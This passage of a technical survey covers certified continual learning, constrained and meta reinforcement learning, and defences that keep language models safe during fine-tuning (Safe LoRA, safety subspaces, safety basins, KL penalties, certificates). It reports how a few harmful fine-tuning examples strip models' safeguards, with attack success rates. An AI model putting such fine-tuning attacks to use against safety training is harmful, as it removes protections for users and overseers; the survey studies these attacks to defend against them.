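| EWC | 97.0 | 76.9 | 18.9 | 67.3 | 70.3 | 11.8 |
| LwF | 97.0 | 82.8 | 49.4 | 93.0 | 77.0 | 13.9 |
| InterContiNet | 98.9 | 77.8 | 40.7 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 19.1 |
| All tasks at once | 99.7 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 93.1 | 90.5 | 82.7 |

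When classes are added, a network with 19% accuracy on MNIST recognises little beyond the last two digits it learned. InterContiNet's boxes did much better than EWC in this setting, but LwF, which restricts outputs instead of weights, did better still. LwF also led by a very wide margin on the 20-task sequence, although it provides no guarantees.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared their method with EWC, LwF and InterContiNet on Split-MNIST, averaging results over 100 runs. All the continual learning methods did well when the task was identified. In the other two settings, accuracy fell as tasks accumulated, but their method stayed competitive while also guaranteeing a minimum accuracy. It also retained performance on the first task better when the domain changed.

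The setting with added classes is hard for boxes because a network trained on only two digits confidently picks one of them for every image, so its weights may be far from any that would pick a third. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore penalised confident answers to random noise during training, which keeps the weights closer to ones that would give other answers.

On Split-CIFAR, they trained a large network on the first task and then adjusted only its final part, so the certificates apply to a small classifier on top of fixed features. When the domain changed, their measured accuracy was consistently higher than that of the other methods, but their certified accuracy was lower than the other methods' accuracy without any guarantee. Adding classes remained extremely hard for every method. The main text describes five tasks, but the appendix lists four, each pairing one animal with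 one vehicle. Four is more plausible for the domain setting because the dataset has only four kinds of vehicle.

A small gap between certified and measured accuracy can be a bad sign, because it may mean that the box has shrunk to a point. Such a box contains only one network, so the certificate can equal that network's accuracy. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues interpret InterContiNet's tight bounds as evidence of this collapse.

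SafeAdapt does certify policies, but Anisimov and colleagues tested it over only one change of task.

### Ways to regain room

A learner that has stored examples from earlier tasks can compute a new box around its current weights and certify it on all the stored examples jointly. This box may extend beyond the old ones, so the learner can leave their intersection. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tried this with buffers of 1,000, 5,000 and 15,000 examples. The learner recomputed the box whenever accuracy on the current Split-MNIST task was below 65%, up to seven times per task when classes were added.

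The buffers always helped on Split-MNIST when the domain changed. When classes were added, the largest buffer outperformed A-GEM, a method that uses stored examples to correct each update but gives no guarantee. When the task was identified, the buffers made little difference because the original boxes already left enough room.

Recomputing the box weakens the original guarantee, however. After the first task, the engineers could say that no later update would leave the certified box, but now they can say this only until the next recomputation. Each new box is also based on only 200 examples per task. By Hoeffding's inequality, extending a guarantee from 200 examples to new inputs with 95% confidence requires a margin of 8.7 percentage points. The printed algorithm sets a single limit for the pooled examples, whereas the theory sets one for each task. Three old tasks at 100% accuracy and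 a fourth at 60% would therefore pass a pooled requirement of 90%.

Keeping several certified boxes per task is another option, since boxes that extend in different directions suit different future tasks. The learner must stay in at least one box from every earlier task, so ten boxes for each of four tasks give 10,000 possible combinations. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues have not yet tested how much deliberately varied boxes would help.

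Examples from an expected task can show which weights need room to change, but the gain depends on fixing the right share of weights. In one test with handwritten digits, accuracy on the second task was 73% with 82.5% of the weights fixed, but 7% or less with 95% fixed. The method also requires knowing in advance what the later task will be. This may be realistic for medical devices, where US Food and Drug Administration guidelines allow pre-planned updates if the manufacturer can show in advance that they are safe.

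Using separate parameters for each task removes the need to stay within the intersection of the safe regions. The arm could store one pair of gains for light parcels, another for heavy ones and a third for open boxes, and each pair would only have to meet its own condition. However, memory use grows with the number of tasks, and the arm has to identify the task before it acts. If it misidentifies an open box as a heavy parcel, it may use gains that spill the contents, even though each policy is safe for its own load.

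### Constraints that change

A certificate covers only the dynamics and limit it was computed for. If parcels become more fragile and the limit on the sum of the arm's gains drops to 1.6, a box certified for a limit of 2 does not guarantee that the new limit is met. If the limit rises to 2.4, the old box is still valid but stricter than necessary.

Online learning theory describes how well a learner can follow such changes. In round t the learner chooses x_t, and only then finds out the loss f_t and the constraint g_t(x) ≤ 0. Besides its regret, it tries to limit its total violation,

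V_T = Σ max(0, g_t(x_t)).

If the arm's gains add up to 2 and the limit for that day turns out to be 1.6, the total violation grows by 0.4. No algorithm can guarantee zero violation here, because the learner acts before it knows the limit. *Revisiting Projection-Free Online Learning with Time-Varying Constraints* (2025) therefore treats these constraints as soft, meaning the learner may break them in some rounds but should meet them on average in the long run.

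For convex problems, *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) proves that a learner can limit the growth of both regret and total constraint violation to √t, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing how long it will run. The algorithm adds the constraint to the loss with a weight that increases steeply as violations accumulate. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on total violation rises from 100 after 10,000 rounds to 1,000 after a million, while the average per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

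*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) cites a 2009 result that if constraints can change arbitrarily, no learner can keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than the number of rounds. This seems to contradict the √t bounds, but those bounds compare the learner only with fixed choices that satisfy the constraint in every round, which exist only if the intersection is not empty. The 2009 result uses a higher standard because it allows comparison with choices that satisfy the constraints only on average. The 2026 paper also describes an algorithm whose regret and violation are of order √T + C, where C measures how much the losses and constraints change. If they change substantially in every round, C grows as fast as T and the bound is useless.

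### Starting each task from a better policy

Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply online learning to a sequence of constrained Markov decision processes. Their method learns a separate policy for each task rather than one policy that is safe on every task, and it uses experience from earlier tasks to choose a better starting policy for the next.

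Within a task, an algorithm called CRPO makes M updates. Each update raises the reward if the cost limits are met, and otherwise lowers a cost that is too high. With learning rate α and costs of at most 1 per step, the same bound applies to the final policy's shortfall in reward and to its excess cost:

2D/(αM) + 4α|S||A|/(1 − γ)³.

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. D is the KL divergence of the starting policy from the task's best safe policy, averaged over the states that the best safe policy visits. Starting closer to that policy therefore improves both reward and safety. After each task, the outer learner moves the starting policy towards the policy that CRPO found.

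In the idealised version of the theorem, where the learner finds out the best policy after each task, the average excess cost over T tasks is at most of order

(1/√M) √(log T / T + D*²),

where D*² is the average divergence from the best common starting policy. If all tasks have the same solution, D* is zero and the bound keeps falling as tasks accumulate. Suppose instead that half the tasks call for a soft push 90% of the time and a hard push otherwise, and the other half call for the reverse. The best common start chooses each push half the time, which gives D*² ≈ 0.37, and further tasks cannot lower the bound beyond that. On a grid with 16 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, the single-task bound with this divergence and the best learning rate is about 870/√M. Getting it down to 1, when no policy's total cost can exceed 10, takes about 750,000 updates per task.

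On Frozen Lake and Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, this method reached high rewards and low violations faster than starting from a random policy or from an average of earlier policies. On Acrobot, a policy trained on another task earned more reward but broke both constraints. Simple averaging did poorly even when the tasks were similar.

The guarantee is weak for a robot that learns while it operates. It covers the policy at the end of each task, not the policies the robot runs while learning. It also averages violations over tasks and lets negative violations count, so a task well below its limit can offset one above it. The proof requires the starting policy to give every action some minimum probability, including forbidden ones. If that minimum is 1%, a starting policy that faces the same situation 100 times has at least a 63% chance of taking a given forbidden action at least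 once. Khattar and colleagues leave achieving zero violation to future work.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, guarantee with high probability that every policy used on the new task meets its expected-cost limit. Their agent first trains in simulators, where violations do no harm, and learns good policies for many possible tasks, plus one policy that is safe on all of them. On the real task, it starts with the safe policy and gradually mixes in better ones. If the safe policy's cost is 0.2 below the limit and a better policy's is 0.8 above it, the agent may use the better one in up to 20% of episodes, though those episodes still exceed the limit, as with other mixed policies.

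The method assumes that some policy is safe on every possible task with a margin. This again requires the safe sets to have a non-empty intersection, but here the sets contain policies rather than weights. A conflict like the one between heavy parcels and open boxes would still rule out such a policy unless it could tell the two apart.

*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) estimates the probability that an agent will never enter an unsafe state, given its physical state and its belief about the current task. The paper uses this probability instead of a limit on expected cost because such a limit permits violations in particular states. Suppose a robot arm can safely move light parcels at full speed but not heavy ones, and one parcel in ten is heavy. Starting at full speed then has a 90% chance of being safe. If the arm first lifts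 slowly and gets a motor reading that occurs with 90% of light parcels and 10% of heavy ones, the chance that full speed is safe rises to about 99%. The arm needs no task label, but its belief is only as good as the range of tasks it trained on. In practice, a neural network also has to approximate that belief.

### Retiring a constraint

Removing an old constraint may be the simplest way to regain room in the safe region, and sometimes it can be done without reducing safety. If a force limit of 1.6 replaces a limit of 2 for the same parcels, every policy that meets the new limit also meets the old one. Engineers can also retire a constraint when the situation it covers cannot return, such as when the depot has permanently stopped accepting open boxes. A long period without open boxes is weaker evidence that the constraint is no longer needed, because they may just have become rare.

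The learning algorithm should not make this decision. Its reward usually leaves out the harm that the constraints prevent, so a rule that removed whichever constraint reduced reward the most would remove those that block harmful but high-reward behaviour. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' algorithm stops when the intersection is empty, which leaves the choice to people. Those people should include whoever is responsible for the machine's safety, not only the team that wants it to learn the next task. If a regulator approved the machine based on the old certificate, the regulator would probably have to agree as well.

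Engineers can make the decision easier to reverse by saving the old safe region's limits on the weights. If open boxes return, clipping the weights to those limits makes the policy safe for them again, though this may undo later learning or move the weights outside the safe regions for newer tasks. The arm must also detect that open boxes are back, and it may spill their contents until it does.

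## Do these methods carry over to language models?

Engineers can state the parcel arm's safety conditions as inequalities, add one for a new load and retire it later. A language model is a policy too, but its safety conditions are much harder to state. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and its weights θ determine how likely each token is. If c(x, y) measures the harm that reply y to prompt x does, the safe region has the familiar form

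K = {θ : E[c(x, y)] ≤ d},

where the average runs over the prompts that people send and the replies that the model gives.

No instrument measures c for text, because harm depends on meaning and context. A paragraph about the lethal dose of a drug may help a nurse protect a patient or help someone else poison one. Harm also usually depends on the whole reply, so nobody can label single tokens as unsafe the way SafeAdapt labels moves on a grid. Listing every critical state is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens.

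Researchers test a language model on a sample of harmful prompts and report the attack success rate, the share of prompts that the model does not refuse. AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts that ask for harmful behaviour. If a model refuses all of them, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 0.6% of prompts of the same kind. This bound does not apply to other kinds of prompts, which attackers look for.

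Recognising a refusal is also error-prone. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, searched replies for refusal keywords. A base model without safety training sometimes just repeated its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and the search counted this as a refusal. The opposite error, missing a refusal, also occurs. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, fine-tuned a Llama-2 chat model on two datasets and measured attack success rates of 87% and 96%. But GPT-4 rated the replies at an average of 2.25 and 4.66 respectively, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

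### Safety lost in fine-tuning

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even if the new data are harmless. Peng and colleagues write that a deliberate attack using only ten harmful examples undermined the safeguards of both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2.

Later experiments confirm the problem in newer models. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, which made up one-fifth of the data. The accuracy of Qwen-2.5 7B on a mathematics test rose from 74% to 81%, but its harm score also rose, from 1.30 to 1.96, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the increase in harm.

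How much safety a model loses in fine-tuning depends on the fine-tuning data. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared three kinds of data on Qwen2.5-7B. Data similar to the original training data did little damage, while Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, left the model closer to losing its safeguards. Ten training steps on harmful data destroyed the safeguards but left the model's other abilities intact.

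Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat this loss as catastrophic forgetting and apply remedies from continual learning. Across three model families and three tasks, these remedies gave lower attack success rates than standard fine-tuning, with clean and with poisoned data. The best was DER (dark experience replay), which stores old examples x together with the network's outputs z on them and minimises

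L_new(θ) + α Σ ‖z − h_θ(x)‖²,

where h_θ(x) is the present output. Like learning without forgetting, DER constrains outputs and gives no guarantee.

Every round of customisation risks damaging a language model's safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that even harmless text can produce weight updates that cause this damage, and uses gradients to choose which examples to train on.

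### Projecting updates onto an alignment subspace

Hsu and colleagues' method, Safe LoRA, acts on the weights. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and learns a change ΔW = ABᵀ, where A and B have only a few columns. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and A and B have eight columns each, LoRA learns 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Safe LoRA compares two published versions of a model, usually the base model and the chat model that developers made from it. For each layer, it computes

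V = W_aligned − W_unaligned and Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

Multiplying an update ΔW by Ĉ projects it onto the subspace that the columns of V span. After fine-tuning, the method computes the cosine similarity between ΔW and ĈΔW in each layer. If it is below a threshold τ, the method replaces ΔW with ĈΔW.

This differs from projection onto a safe region, because a subspace limits neither the length nor the sign of an update. For example, adding the update −V to the aligned weights restores the unaligned model, but Safe LoRA leaves −V unchanged because it lies entirely within the subspace and its cosine is therefore 1. The formula also has no effect if V is square and invertible, because Ĉ is then the identity matrix.

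In practice, Hsu and colleagues use a substitute that takes about 1/250 of the time to compute:

C = VVᵀ/‖V‖,

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. This matrix is not a projection, since applying it twice gives a different result from applying it once. It also rescales the update. For a square V, the average scaling factor over all directions equals the root-mean-square size of V's entries. If that size is 0.001, C shrinks an update in a typical direction to a thousandth of its length, which nearly cancels the fine-tuning in that layer.

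The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Quality is a score out of 10 for general conversation, except in the dialogue test, where it measures agreement with reference summaries. The comparison method adds ten safety examples to the fine-tuning data.

| Fine-tuning data | Method | Quality | Harm score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 6.31 (summaries: 34%) | 1.06 | 3.0% |
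| 100 harmful examples | LoRA | 4.54 | 4.66 | 95.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | Safety examples | 5.74 | 1.06 | 1.2% |
| 100 harmful examples | Safe LoRA | 6.34 | 1.06 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 dialogues, 100 harmful examples | LoRA | 50.7% | 2.63 | 45.5% |
| 1,000 dialogues, 100 harmful examples | Safety examples | 50.2% | 1.32 | 10.3% |
| 1,000 dialogues, 100 harmful examples | Safe LoRA | 49.8% | 1.30 | 8.8% |
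| Alpaca, about 50,000 examples | LoRA | 5.06 | 2.25 | 86.7% |
| Alpaca, about 50,000 examples | Safety examples | 5.64 | 2.04 | 80.0% |
| Alpaca, about 50,000 examples | Safe LoRA | 5.62 | 1.09 | 6.7% |

In the test with only harmful examples, Safe LoRA changed every layer and returned the model almost exactly to where it started, as one would expect if C cancels most of the update. The dialogue test is more informative because the model had something useful to learn. Safe LoRA changed seven layers, about 11% of them, and kept nearly all of the improvement in summaries. Adding ten safety examples to the training data worked almost as well in that test, but it failed on Alpaca, where they made up only one example in 5,000.

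The main experiments do not show whether the direction of V matters. One could test this by shrinking the updates in the same seven layers without using V and comparing the results. Hsu and colleagues also tested the exact formula on the harmful examples and got a harm score of 1.18. With an invertible V, the score would have stayed at 4.66, so either V did not have full rank or rounding errors distorted the inverse.

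Safe LoRA's threshold, τ, also needs tuning for each model. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reran Safe LoRA on Llama and Qwen models with values of τ from 0.1 to 1.0. If τ is chosen by measuring the fine-tuned model's safety, the check happens after the update, so the method then gives no a priori guarantee.

### Evidence against a separate safety subspace

Safe LoRA assumes that V, the difference between aligned and unaligned weights, contains directions specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models. They sorted the directions in V by how far alignment had moved the weights along them and took the top k as the candidate safety subspace. They compared this subspace with k randomly chosen directions from V and with subspaces from random matrices.

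The researchers first fine-tuned on either mathematics problems or harmful examples and kept only the part of each update inside the candidate subspace. The subspace retained the same share of both updates, and both were more effective when restricted to it than when restricted to random subspaces of the same size. A subspace that encoded safety should have affected the two updates differently. The top directions seem instead to be those in which any change strongly affects the model's behaviour.

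The next test used the mixed dataset and removed the part of the update inside the subspace. Harm decreased, but accuracy on mathematics also decreased, and did so faster than with random subspaces. Keeping part of a mixed update was no more selective. With half of the directions, Qwen-2.5 3B kept a third of the gain in accuracy and about two fifths of the increase in harm.

These results might only mean that the researchers had chosen the wrong subspace. They therefore compared the main directions of different updates with each other, using

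overlap = ‖QᵀR‖² / min(k, m),

where the k columns of Q and the m columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two sets of directions. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. Harmful fine-tuning and alignment change safety in opposite ways, so a safety subspace should appear as an overlap between them. All pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, but the largest overlap was between harmful and useful fine-tuning. In a final test, harmful and harmless prompts also activated overlapping directions inside the networks.

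Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that defences based on linear subspaces can reduce harm only by reducing useful learning by a similar amount. Their evidence is strong against subspaces built from the largest weight changes, which most such defences use, but weaker against linear subspaces in general, because refusing a request might depend on a small change that this method ranks low. They tested no models larger than seven billion weights, and a curved safe region could exist even if no linear one does.

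*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA changes a model along directions nearly perpendicular to the main directions of its existing weights. Their similarity was typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 when safety training changed all the weights. This seems to conflict with the result from Ponkshe and colleagues, but they compare safety training with later fine-tuning rather than with the existing weights. A safety update can be perpendicular to the existing weights and still overlap with later updates.

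### Softer projections and moving targets

Later methods change how they treat the unwanted part of an update. *CSULoRA* (2026) keeps the part that agrees with an estimated safety subspace and weakens the rest instead of deleting it. In the simplest problem of this kind, the method looks for the X that minimises

‖X − D‖² + λ‖X‖²,

where D is the unwanted part. The solution is X = D/(1 + λ), so λ = 1 halves it. The paper reports much lower attack success rates with most of the useful learning intact, but a large enough D still gets through.

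*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) treats safe fine-tuning as constrained optimisation, in which the model has to improve on a new task and keep its behaviour on harmful prompts. It uses a null space, the set of changes that leave a layer's output on chosen inputs unchanged:

ΔW h = 0 for every chosen input h.

If h = (1, 1), the change (0.3, −0.3) meets this condition. For a slightly different input, (1, 0.8), the same change shifts the output by 0.06. The protection is therefore exact only for the chosen inputs and approximate for rephrased versions of them.

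*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that such defences do not account for how updates change direction during training. Early updates may be perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety, but the curvature of the new task's loss bends later updates towards them. Under the paper's conditions, the damage to alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies the damage by 16. The fourth power makes sense if the drift grows with the square of time, like distance under constant acceleration, and the damage grows with the square of the drift.

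The criticism applies most directly to methods that check only the first updates. If a learner removes the same directions from every update, the sum of the updates can't contain them. But the directions that matter for safety may change as the weights change, in which case a subspace computed before training protects the wrong ones.

### Safety basins

Without a safety subspace, a model might still have a safe neighbourhood. Peng and colleagues looked for one by moving the weights of four chat models in random directions d and measuring the attack success rate S at each point:

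f(α) = S(θ + αd).

Peng and colleagues moved each model's weights by αd, with d scaled so that α = 0.5 changes each layer by half its own size. The attack success rate hardly changed near the original weights, then rose sharply farther away. They call the flat region a safety basin and score it by its average safety margin, which has a maximum of 100. The basin's shape also depends on the system prompt, and removing the prompt lowered one Mistral model's score from 74 to 21.

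A basin measured along random directions is very different from a certified region. With seven billion weights, a random direction has a cosine of about 0.00001 with any particular direction. A random step therefore has to be about 100,000 times as long as a targeted one to move the model equally far in a dangerous direction. *AsFT* (2025) formally defines the basin using two random directions, so the definition describes a two-dimensional slice of a space with billions of dimensions.

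For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the AdvBench score unchanged up to a given distance. But a short move along the worst direction they found destroyed all of the model's abilities.

Fine-tuning follows gradients, so its direction is not random. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, Llama-2 had a wider safety margin than Vicuna, another chat model, but the extra width provided little protection. After training on ten harmful examples, the attack success rate was 85% for Llama-2 and 89% for Vicuna. Adding 100 safe examples to 100 harmful ones kept both models inside their basins, and attack success rates were close to zero.

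### Staying close to a reference model

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. The learner maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the reward and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy. This is a soft version of a baseline constraint. The policy that maximises it is

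π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the reference model complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 times, and the reward for complying is 1 higher than for refusing. If the KL penalty has weight β = 0.5, the new policy complies 0.7% of the time. With β = 0.1, it complies 96% of the time, so a reward that is large enough relative to β overrides the penalty.

A hard limit on the divergence for each prompt would be stronger than a penalty. By Pinsker's inequality, a limit of 0.02 would keep the probability of a harmful reply to that prompt from rising by more than √(0.02/2) = 0.1. But the penalty uses an average over training prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful and the policy switches from refusing it 99.9% of the time to complying 99.9% of the time. The divergence on that prompt is about 6.9, which adds only 0.0007 to the average. If the training data contain no harmful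 prompts, the penalty doesn't measure the change.

DER can avoid this gap if its stored examples include harmful prompts, because it then penalises changes in the model's responses to prompts where refusals matter. Like other baseline constraints, both penalties also preserve the old model's mistakes.

### Certified text classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their certified boxes, which limit where the weights can go, on language tasks. In the hate-speech experiment, five existing models, including ones from OpenAI and Alibaba, were kept frozen and used to turn each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The team trained only a linear layer that used the embedding to classify the comment as hateful or not.

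They trained this layer on Jigsaw, a set of labelled comments, and computed a box of weights that guaranteed a minimum balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) on that dataset. They then updated the layer on each of five other hate-speech datasets, including one about emoji, while keeping its weights inside the box. In a second experiment, they used the same procedure for sentiment analysis. They trained the layer to sort English texts into negative, neutral and positive, then adapted it to other languages.

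A single linear layer avoids the main weakness of interval bound propagation. If weight i can move by rᵢ in either direction, the score for an embedding x changes by at most

Σ rᵢ|xᵢ|,

and some weights in the box reach this limit exactly. No excess width builds up, because there are no further layers. The bound on average accuracy remains cautious, since the weights that are worst for one comment may not be worst for another.

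In both experiments, the boxes guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original task. Accuracy on the new task was sometimes slightly lower than without the restriction and sometimes matched or beat the baseline. The hate-speech baseline always used M2-BERT embeddings, so when a classifier built on another company's embeddings beats it, the embeddings may be the reason. As with handwritten digits, examples from the next task helped to shape the box and never reduced performance.

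Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe these results as the first evidence that formal guarantees of this kind can work in real systems built on language models. That claim is fair for the classifier, which could serve as a content filter that keeps learning. But the certificate covers only the classifier's accuracy on labelled comments, and the experiments did not involve updating a language model's weights or generating text with one. The team hopes that a developer could one day publish a model with a certified region, so that customers could fine-tune it without removing its safeguards, although the early layers of a deep network would be nearly frozen.

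### Certificates for models that generate text

Several recent certificates cover generated text, but they assume the model stays fixed. *C-SafeGen* (2026) computes an upper limit, valid with high probability, on the risk that a model produces unsafe text. The limit applies to one configuration of the model, so it must be recalculated after an update. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) certifies a defence that randomly alters characters in a prompt to disable hidden attacks. The certificate covers changes to the prompt and relies on probabilities estimated by testing a particular model.

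*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers a model that judges whether another model's replies are safe. Its certificate limits how much worse the judge can do on new replies than on the sample, provided that fine-tuning changed the judge in a way that has a short description. In a simple bound of this type, an adaptation that takes b bits to describe has an error gap of at most

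√[(b ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N]

with probability 1 − β. With 10,000 examples and β = 0.05, a gap of 0.1 allows only about 280 bits, while seven billion 16-bit weights take 112 billion. The paper accordingly finds that changing all the weights generally gives no useful bound at its sample sizes. Its certificate also assumes that the model under judgement stays the same, so further training of that model invalidates it.

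Chen and colleagues come closest to certifying a region of weights for a whole language model. They average a model's benchmark score over copies with random noise in their weights, and prove that the size of the basin limits how much any fine-tuning can reduce this average. A standard bound for Gaussian noise gives an idea of the distances involved. If the average score is p and the noise in each weight has standard deviation σ, then after an update of total length ‖δ‖ the average is at least

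Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.01, the guaranteed score falls to one half at a length of 0.023. Spread evenly over seven billion weights, that allows each weight to change by about 0.0000003, which is usually too small for the 16-bit numbers that store the weights to register. The guarantee also covers the average over noisy copies on one benchmark, so it does not say how the original model will answer a harmful prompt outside that benchmark.
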